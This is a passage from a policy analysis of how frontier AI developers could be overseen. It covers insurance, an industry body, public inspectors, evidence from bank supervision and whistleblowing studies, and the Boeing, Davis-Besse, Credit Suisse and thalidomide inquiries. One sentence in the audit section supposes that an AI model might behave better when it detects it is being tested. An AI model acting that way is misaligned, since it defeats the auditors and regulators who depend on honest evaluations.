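AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a model loses its own money, so it has a reason to judge accurately even though the developer is its customer. In effect, this pays insurers for accuracy, measured by the size of their claims instead of by back-checks.

Thomas doubts that insurers can cover the harms that matter most. The pool of private insurers for American nuclear plants offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft. Suppose an AI insurer had the same limit in the eight-week example, where waiting cuts the chance of a $100 billion incident from 2% to 0.2%. Waiting would cut the insurer's expected payout from $10 million to $1 million, so it might charge $9 million more to insure the early release. The developer would pay that rather than lose $700 million by waiting.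 Insurance would change the decision only if the developer's legal liability and the insurer's cover both rose by about $34 billion, the increase calculated earlier for a penalty after an incident.

Thomas also points to insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure, and eventually succeeded mainly by requiring basic precautions such as installing software updates. This suggests that AI insurers could reduce common, moderately costly failures, which would soon give them plenty of claims to learn from. It gives less reason to expect insurers to judge well the risk of a failure that has never happened.

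#### An industry body

Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organization supervised by the federal government. It would be modeled on FINRA, which is funded by industry fees and writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would give similar powers to the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association of AI developers, and require large developers to join. The Forum could require tests before release, fine members or suspend their models. It could also pay market salaries, which a government agency often can't, and update minor rules immediately, though the supervising agency could reverse them.

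With only one such body, a developer could not shop for a lenient checker. All members would face the same delay, so none would lose customers to a rival by waiting. But as in the eight-week example, waiting could still cost each developer more than it saved, and then they would all have a reason to vote for a shorter test.

The developers would be well placed to get their way, because each would have a seat on the board. Thomas accepts that capture is a real concern, especially in a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members, and would add independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene. Thomas replies to critics that developers already lobby in private and that an agency can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands. The Gujarat experiment doesn't settle this dispute, because plants there had no say over the central pool or the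 auditors' fees, whereas AI developers would help run the body they paid for.

#### Public inspectors

California's inspectors worked for the state, so they had no clients to lose. Using government inspectors is the simplest way to avoid an auditor's conflict of interest, though an inspector may still hope for a job with a company they inspect. Critics usually object that governments lack the expertise and can't match the industry's salaries, which is why Brundage and colleagues would avoid relying on governments alone. Gujarat's experience gives this objection some support, since its court turned to private auditors after government inspections had failed.

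A regulator could assign private auditors to developers, pay the auditors from a levy and have its own staff repeat a sample of their tests. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the Gujarat reform. The regulator could also repeat a random share of the tests behind the certificates that internal safety officers sign. An officer under pressure to approve a model could then tell her managers that the regulator might catch a false result.

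Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few organizations can assess a frontier model. Each new auditor would also need secure access to the developer's most valuable secrets and time to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries. This would save time but also let the auditor and the developer's staff grow closer, which Tirole thought made collusion easier.

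Any of these arrangements would be incomplete if developers could opt out. Around 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, despite the threat of closure, and especially dirty plants appeared to be among them. California's SB 813, which failed to pass in 2026, would have made verification voluntary in return for protection from lawsuits, so the developer with the most to hide would have had good reason to stay out.

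### Harms that no trial can count

Researchers could judge the reforms in Gujarat because pollution happens every day and a second team can measure it again a week later. Injuries are rarer, but enough occurred across hundreds of workplaces for researchers to detect a 9% change. A trial that counted AI catastrophes would be neither practical nor acceptable.

If an eight-week delay cut the risk of a serious incident from 2% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 520 releases with the delay and 520 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Six developers that each released a major model every 110 days would take about 50 years to produce that many. By then, about ten of the releases without the delay would have led to a serious incident, each costing $100 billion.

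A trial could still measure whether auditors report truthfully. A regulator could randomly assign auditors to some releases, let developers choose them for others, and repeat a sample of the tests in both groups. Within a few years, this might show whether auditors chosen by developers omit bad results or understate them. With about 20 releases a year, the trial would detect a difference as large as the one in Gujarat, but probably not a small one.

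Even an honest auditor can measure the wrong thing. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, but there is no such standard for a safe AI model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters harder that day. A developer could prepare for an audit similarly, and an AI model might behave better if it detected that it was being tested. A back-check using the same test would then repeat the auditor's error.

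## Statistical studies of supervision, penalties and internal risk officers

Researchers studying whether powerful risk officers make a difference have to rely on records of what companies did, because no one has randomly assigned powerful officers to some companies and weak ones to others. The most convincing studies use a law or an accident that changed a company's oversight for reasons unrelated to the company.

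Most of the evidence on internal officers comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer tries to limit profitable bets by colleagues whose bonuses depend on those bets, much as an AI safety officer would have to resist pressure from a launch team. When a large bank fails, outsiders bear part of the loss.

### Banks with strong risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about how each bank managed risk:

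1. Whether it had a chief risk officer for the whole company.
2. Whether that person was an executive officer.
3. Whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives.
4. The risk officer's pay, excluding shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay.
5. Whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance.
6. Whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

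They combined these into one score using principal component analysis, which chooses weights that capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. The score includes pay as a sign of influence, because outsiders can sometimes find out what people at a bank earn but not who wins arguments there. Companies had to publish the pay of only their top five executives, so the researchers estimated the rest.

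Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5% to 13% less tail risk in the following year. That would reduce the typical fall of 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a modest improvement.

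The main threat to this conclusion is that a cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer might add nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this possibility. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Their attitude to risk seems not to have changed after the crisis.

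Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer at the same time. They also predicted each bank's score from the changes that other banks of similar size had made after 1998, since another bank's new risk officer shouldn't directly make this one safer. The link between strong risk management and lower tail risk remained, but they believe that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

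Their index gives little guidance on which feature a law should require. When they replaced it with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure had a detectable link to tail risk.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to. They recorded how 372 American banks managed risk in 2006 and followed their share prices from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank lost 38%. They tested each feature separately instead of combining them into an index. Banks with a chief risk officer on the executive board did no better than the others, and neither did banks with a risk committee.

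Aebi and his colleagues could also find out whom the risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. They compared banks where the officer reported to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither reporting line, allowing for differences such as size and capital. A dollar invested in a bank ended the period worth about 24 cents more if the officer reported to the board, and about 28 cents less if the officer reported to the chief executive. They think that a chief executive who wants growth may give the risk officer's concerns too little attention, which in Tirole's terms would mean that the warning hadn't reached someone who wanted to hear it.

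The differences are large, but only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. A few lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the result. The researchers also had no good way to rule out that banks whose officer reported to the board were more careful to begin with.

The board's effort seems to have mattered. Among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee did worse than those without one unless the committee met often. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a committee had to meet seven times a year for its bank to do better than banks without one, while the average committee met about four times. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some estimates they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time.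 An AI safety officer who reports to a board of that kind would be taking concerns to people who also want the launch.

Both studies also measure success mainly by share prices and profits, so they show how well banks protected their own shareholders. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk management were more profitable, even outside the crisis years. A risk officer who keeps a bank from short-sighted decisions that would hurt the bank itself is useful, but the job is harder when commercial incentives conflict with safety, because caution then reduces the company's profits.

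### When the law creates the post

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used the law to test whether these committees and officers themselves make banks safer.

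The researchers explain their method in a 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Some banks already had the required committee or officer when the law passed, while others had to create them. If a committee or officer reduces risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to create them. The researchers also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it. Their data covered 2005 to 2018, and they measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

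Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* reports 120 versions of the analysis. In 83% of them, the required risk oversight posts had no statistically significant effect on bank risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3%, about what chance alone might produce, and significantly higher in 14%. According to the paper, banks started paying more attention to risk in these years, but not because of the new posts.

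This is better evidence about what a law can achieve than the two earlier studies, because it concerns banks that had not chosen to have these posts, and those are the banks a law has to change. The researchers suggest that some may have treated the requirement as a nuisance or appointed people who couldn't catch serious problems. Others may have felt safer with a risk officer and so taken more risk. Ellul and Yerramilli had described a similar possibility, that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy their supervisors while traders and executives keep the real power.

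The study is limited because Dodd-Frank changed many other rules for both groups at once, and because there were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to make the second comparison for chief risk officers. It also tested only whether a bank had the posts. The Act didn't give the risk officer a veto over the bank's trades, so the result provides little evidence about officers who have a legally binding power to stop a company's actions and are protected from dismissal. It does count against a law that merely requires each AI developer to name a chief safety officer.

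### When the supervisors left

The relocation of an American supervisory office for political reasons allowed researchers to study what happens when the rules stay the same but most of the supervisors leave. In the early 1980s, twelve regional offices supervised savings and loan associations, lenders that mostly financed home purchases. The office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was in Little Rock, Arkansas. Texas had sought to have it in Dallas since the 1950s, and it moved there in 1983, after Arkansas lost influence in Congress.

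The office moved within months and offered its staff little help with relocating. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. These two shared almost 500 lenders, although later in the decade three per supervisor was the most considered normal. Supervision took about two years to recover.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered lenders in this district with those elsewhere. Both groups had to follow the same rules, and their risky property lending had followed similar trends before the move. Afterwards, it rose by an extra 3.5 to 5 percentage points of total assets in the district, and by about 7 points by the end of 1985. Lenders there also grew 15% to 21% more than the others. The average lender's net worth was only about 3.5% of its assets, so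 even modest losses on the new loans could bankrupt it.

These lenders' capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, fell by about one percentage point as a share of assets when measured without accounting devices such as goodwill and deferred losses. Their reported capital included these items and rose slightly, which made the lenders look safer. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own safety reports could be misled in the same way.

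Early in 1986, the other regional offices lent the district 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The extra risk-taking stopped when they arrived, and the inspections led to more than 500 criminal referrals. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. That is roughly $146 million for each person who resigned, though they describe their method as naive.

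The increase in risk does not seem to be due to falling oil prices, although several of these states depended on oil. It also appeared when Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, and it remained when they left out Texas. Ordinary commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), reaches the same conclusions.

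It is still a single, extreme episode. Congress had just allowed these lenders to make kinds of loans they knew little about. The government also insured their deposits, so many owners had little of their own money at stake, like the electricity company in Shavell's example.

Later studies point the same way in less extreme conditions. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* reports that banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more after their regulator closed nearby field offices. In *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Shin found that when examiners stopped visiting in person during the COVID-19 pandemic, banks far from their supervisor's office took on riskier assets than those nearby. The supervisor had less informal knowledge of the distant banks. These results fit the case for embedded assessors, who can notice things that a developer leaves out of its reports, but the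 assessors also need someone to report their findings to.

### Two examiners for the same bank

A regulator can also have enough staff and still be lenient. State-chartered American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the 1990s the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate each bank on factors such as its capital, loan quality and management.

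Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used the rotation between federal and state examiners to compare them. The schedule is fixed in advance, so a bank in trouble can't choose the gentler examiner. The sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners sometimes raised it again on their next turn. The gap was widest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

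The stricter federal examiners also changed how banks behaved. Under them, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital, and their profits fell. Some of these changes began shortly before the examiners were due, so banks were evidently preparing for their arrival.

Agarwal and his colleagues found that state examiners were lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy, since they were more lenient where unemployment was high. Shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job, the kind of capture that Laffont and Tirole had modeled. A state regulator could be just as reluctant to slow down AI companies that employ many local people and pay a lot of tax.

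The rotation makes the difference in ratings convincing, but it does not show which examiner was right. On that question, Agarwal and colleagues point out that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and that banks in those states were less likely to repay government aid after the crisis. This evidence is weaker because a bad local economy could cause both lenient ratings and bank failures. They also found that banks whose state examiners had been especially lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

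Two regulators are therefore not always safer than one. Both used to examine a bank in the same period, and supervision became more lenient when they began to alternate, because the tougher one was present only half the time. If state and federal agencies shared responsibility for AI, it would be better for each to be able to act at any time.

### Fines that neighbors notice

Companies have to guess their chance of having to pay a fine, although the simplest version of the deterrence condition assumes they know it. They can learn from what happens to other companies. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this learning at 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their water pollution monthly to one of 23 state or federal authorities.

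Violations across the state fell by about two thirds in the year after an authority imposed one additional fine. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill. Slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation in a typical month, so a reduction of that size would leave about 0.7%. Formal orders and warnings without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection reduced violations much less than an additional fine. This may help explain why extra inspections achieved so little in Gujarat, where the regulator rarely punished anything except extreme pollution.

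The mills reported their own emissions, so fines might have led them to falsify their reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, as they would if they hid violations at other times, and found no significant difference. Employees who falsified reports also risked prison. If authorities tend to impose fines when violations are unusually common, some of the later fall in violations might have happened anyway. Only eight of the 23 authorities fined anyone for these violations, so the estimate depends on a small number of places.

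Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so they would notice if a regulator fined one of them, but they would learn most about that regulator. A large fine in Europe might do little to convince a company that California would impose one too. A regulator that has never fined anyone has no reputation for doing so, which makes its first case unusually important.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied the effect of treating repeat offenders more harshly. Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory that keeps breaking the rules can become a "high priority violator" and face closer attention and larger fines. The researchers built a model of how factories decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, fitted it to enforcement records, and used it to simulate a system that ignored a factory's history. In the simulation, pollution damage was 164%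 higher for the same total in fines.

This strongly supports the escalation ladder, since escalation achieves far more than the same amount of money spread evenly. But the 164% comes from a simulation, so it is accurate only if the simulation correctly describes how factories make decisions. Air pollution also builds up gradually, so a lenient first step does less harm there than it would with a dangerous AI model.

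### When self-policing is real

Many companies promise to find and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when such promises lead to better behavior. It uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to self-policing.

Sites were more likely to keep their commitment to police themselves if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. The sites chose whether to make the commitment, so those that kept it may have been improving already.

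AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks resemble these commitments. On this evidence, a framework is more likely to affect a company's conduct if a regulator regularly checks on the company, and it may have little effect if the company published it mainly to escape a penalty. More discouragingly, the companies with poor records, which most needed to change, were the least likely to do so through self-policing.

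### Employees who report

A regulator often depends on employees to tell it what a company has hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed more of them than did the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that polices the stock market.

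Financial rewards seem to have made a large difference. People who report fraud against the US government can claim a share of the money it recovers. This is especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the health care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study covers only frauds that were discovered.

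Of the employees who reported and whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. In the earlier example, a safety officer who stopped a release had a 30% risk of losing $2 million. If the risk were 82% instead, stopping the release would cost her $1.64 million on average, more than the $1 million sanction for approving a harmful one. If she considered only her own money, she would then approve the release even if she were certain that it would cause harm.

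Rewards of this kind would be harder to design for AI. Paying a share of the recovered money works well after a fraud, when there is money to recover. An engineer who reports a bad test result before release may prevent the harm, leaving no recovered money to share. A legislature would therefore have to offer a fixed reward or a share of the developer's fine for withholding the result.

### The record of the Senior Managers Regime

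Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which can make individual executives answer for failures in their area, has applied to banks since March 2016. In December 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published an evaluation that relied heavily on surveys and interviews. The great majority of responding firms thought the regime had improved people's behavior.

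Managers can usefully report whether they now keep better records or understand their responsibilities more clearly, but they are less reliable judges of whether they take fewer risks, especially when their own regulator is asking. The evaluation also had no comparison group to show how banks would have behaved without the regime. Britain extended the regime to insurers in 2018 and to most other financial firms in 2019, so researchers could in principle compare firms that were already covered with similar firms that weren't yet.

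Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430. He had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. He kept his job. The case was the first of its kind under the regime.

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised an important supplier before moving its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The move locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB had already paid a fine of £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much.

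A small number of cases could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find cases hard to prove, especially since they bear the burden of proof. The fine came five years after the failure at TSB. The paper mills responded to visible penalties, but managers at British banks have seen very few.

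## Accident and failure inquiries

The statistics on banks suggest that supervision matters, but they can't show what happens when somebody has to tell a company to stop. Official inquiries sometimes can. Three of the four cases here went wrong. In the fourth, a new employee at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped keep a dangerous drug off the American market.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

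An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly it. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. They must represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing pays them. An AI law that let a developer's own safety officer sign certificates for a regulator would create a similar job.

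Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the plane met the air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two nearly new planes, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

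The most detailed account of how the FAA came to certify the plane is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. They found that Boeing's representatives had known several things that the FAA needed to know:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
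- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating again and again, which is what happened in both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

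In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing surveyed its representatives that year, when certification work was at its peak. Of those who answered, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers had strong reasons to care about the schedule. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing later rewarded the chief engineer with stock for keeping the program on time.

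Representatives stayed silent partly because they risked trouble at work if they went to the FAA, but also because silence usually broke no rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to share the simulator result.

More information might not have been enough either. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers, including in a dispute about lightning protection on the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

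Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and it can fine a supervisor who interferes with that employee's work. Several failures to disclose information at Boeing would have been illegal under these rules. But these employees still depend for their pay and careers on the company whose planes they check.

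### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected a danger at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and had an order ready. In August 2001, after cracks had appeared in tubes at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect similar tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it already planned to stop the reactor for refueling.

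The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. Eight days later, the director of reactor regulation decided to let the plant run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. On March 7, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's head, a steel cap six inches thick. Acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through to a thin inner lining, which was bulging and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

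In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general published an inquiry into the decision. He found that the staff had allowed the delay "in large part" to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. This was consistent with one of the NRC's performance goals, to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated, but it went against the purpose of the agency's request, which was to get vulnerable plants inspected promptly.

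He also found that the NRC had chosen December 31 for practical reasons rather than on the basis of scientific analysis. Staff then struggled to explain why that date was safer than January 1. A regulator that sets an eight-week testing period for an AI model could face the same difficulty, because nobody can show that the last day of testing is essential. A developer can use that to bargain for a shorter period.

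The most serious finding was that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of a problem before acting, when it was supposed to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe. The director told the inspector general that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it, but all the relevant staff, including the agency's lawyers, had approved it.

Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected most of this in a reply on behalf of all the commissioners. He wrote that the staff had all agreed that the possible cracks posed no significant danger during the extra weeks, and that the cracks they later found were within the range they had predicted. The hole came from corrosion that nobody at the NRC knew about at the time of the decision. He insisted that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. He accepted only that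 the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions.

Meserve is right that the hole alone doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable. The GAO's criticism is harder to dismiss because it concerns what the NRC did with the information it had. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff used guidance meant for licence changes. The GAO's consultants found that the staff's risk estimate was too low, yet even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepted. The NRC did not explain its decision in writing for more than a year, and the GAO could not tell whether the decision had been reasonable. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the GAO's study lacked balance and rejected a recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns.

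NRC inspectors had also seen earlier signs, acid deposits on the vessel head and clogged air monitors, but did not realize what they meant. The agency inspected FirstEnergy less often and asked fewer questions because it rated the company a good performer.

Nobody could inspect the tubes properly while the reactor was running, so postponing the shutdown also delayed the discovery. Pausing the release of an AI model serves the same purpose as a shutdown when the safety team needs time to find out why the model misbehaved. A regulator that demands proof of danger before ordering a pause may be asking for evidence that only the pause can produce.

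### Years of enforcement at Credit Suisse

The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, knew a great deal about Credit Suisse and often acted on that information. In March 2023 the bank was close to insolvency after a series of scandals and a rush of withdrawals, and the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over with state support.

FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) lists the regulator's actions in supervising Credit Suisse. From 2012 it opened 43 preliminary investigations, issued 9 reprimands and filed 16 criminal charges. It completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews, identified 382 problems that the bank had to fix, and classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical.

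The regulator also used stronger measures. It made the bank hold more capital, restricted some of its business and told the bank's chairman that it doubted whether the managers could run the bank in difficult situations. By the end of 2022 the bank had replaced 11 of its 13 top executives. Despite these measures, the weaknesses in the bank's risk management came back.

FINMA said it lacked three main tools: the power to fine the bank, an equivalent of Britain's Senior Managers Regime, and the power to routinely publish the results of its enforcement. To act against a manager, it had to prove that the person's own conduct had caused a serious breach, which was difficult when the bank had not made clear who was responsible for what. It also had little influence over bonuses, which stayed high even in years of large losses. After a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024, FINMA (2024)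 asked again for these tools and also for the power to intervene earlier.

A regulator explaining its own failure has a reason to blame missing powers, but FINMA admits that it could have used some of the powers it had better. It plans to impose extra capital requirements more systematically and have banks disclose them more often. In its annual report for 2024, FINMA accepted criticism that it had given Credit Suisse relief from capital rules with no limit on the amount or duration. The relief was lawful, but FINMA had used its discretion to loosen the rules for the bank.

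It is also unclear how much fines would have helped. Credit Suisse had already paid large fines over its scandals, and FINMA lists those fines among the things that reduced the bank's capital. Another fine would have cost shareholders money without necessarily affecting the managers who took the risks. FINMA's case for holding managers personally responsible is stronger, although the evidence from Britain's regime for doing so is thin.

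The case is a reason not to judge an AI regulator by how busy it is. The regulator could place assessors inside a developer and have them record hundreds of faults while the company changed little. A more useful measure would be how many serious faults the company fixed and how many came back.

### How the FDA held back thalidomide

Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later, her supervisors gave her an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. It was one of her first reviews, and they expected it to be easy.

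Kelsey explained in an oral history for the FDA that a company could legally start selling its drug if the agency failed to object within sixty days. She understood that this had once happened by accident. But the FDA could delay a drug by writing to the company that its application was incomplete and listing what was missing. The company then had to supply more evidence and wait again.

According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey needed proof of danger to deny the application outright, and she had none. To send a letter declaring the application incomplete, she only had to identify gaps in Merrell's evidence. An FDA historian told The World (2013) that the law required the company to show that the drug was safe.

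Merrell's application had many gaps. It included reports from about thirty doctors, but Kelsey thought many were closer to testimonials than scientific studies. The chemist Lee Geismar, who could read the original German documents, found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist Jiro Oyama questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. A problem in any one of their three fields was enough to hold the application. Warsh (2018) notes that heroic accounts of Kelsey standing alone against Merrell often leave out this teamwork.

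Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but did not mention it in several phone calls. She then asked what months of exposure to the drug might do to a fetus. Merrell had no adequate study and did not want to do one, though it offered to add a warning to the label.

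Merrell had five tons of thalidomide ready in American warehouses, and Murray wanted to start selling it in time for Christmas, apparently the best season for sedative sales. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes an aggressive campaign for approval at a time when drug companies expected open access to FDA officials. In September 1961 Merrell brought in outside researchers to argue its case, but they stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy.

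On November 30, 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. The FDA had held the drug back for about 14 months. Kelsey later said that her concern about pregnancy had been theoretical and that the news surprised her.

This success was limited because the FDA controlled sales of thalidomide but had little control over its use before sale. Merrell had given the drug to far more American doctors for trials than the thirty or forty the FDA knew about, and some of those doctors told patients little and kept few records. *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, also from Scientific American, reports that most Americans did not learn of the danger until the summer of 1962. A regulator that controlled the release of AI models but had little control over their use inside the company would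 have a similar gap.

The FDA was also lucky with the timing. Officials had discussed allowing sales with a warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. If the news from Europe had come a year later, Merrell might have met their demands first. In October 1962 Congress strengthened the law. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, as The Independent recounts, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if the FDA did not respond.

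### Information, power and the burden of proof

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Davis-Besse | Credit Suisse | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator did not know | How MCAS had changed and how slowly a test pilot reacted | That acid had corroded the vessel head | Little of importance, though the bank sometimes withheld information | That the drug caused birth defects |
| Power to stop | Could refuse a certificate or ground the plane | Could order a shutdown | Could restrict business, but not impose fines | Could hold an incomplete application |
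| What it did | Certified the plane and grounded it after the second crash | Drafted an order, then accepted a later date | Used many powers for years | Held the application for 14 months |
| Who had to resolve the doubt | Boeing, whose own employees did much of the checking | In practice, the NRC | Usually FINMA | Merrell |

A lack of legal power explains little about these failures. The FAA and the NRC could each have stopped the company it regulated, and FINMA had more ways to intervene than Kelsey did. Missing information explains more of the Boeing case, since FAA officials could not object to a redesign they had not heard about. But Kelsey also lacked the decisive fact, that thalidomide caused birth defects. She succeeded because Merrell had to fill the gaps in the evidence, whereas FirstEnergy benefited from the NRC's uncertainty.

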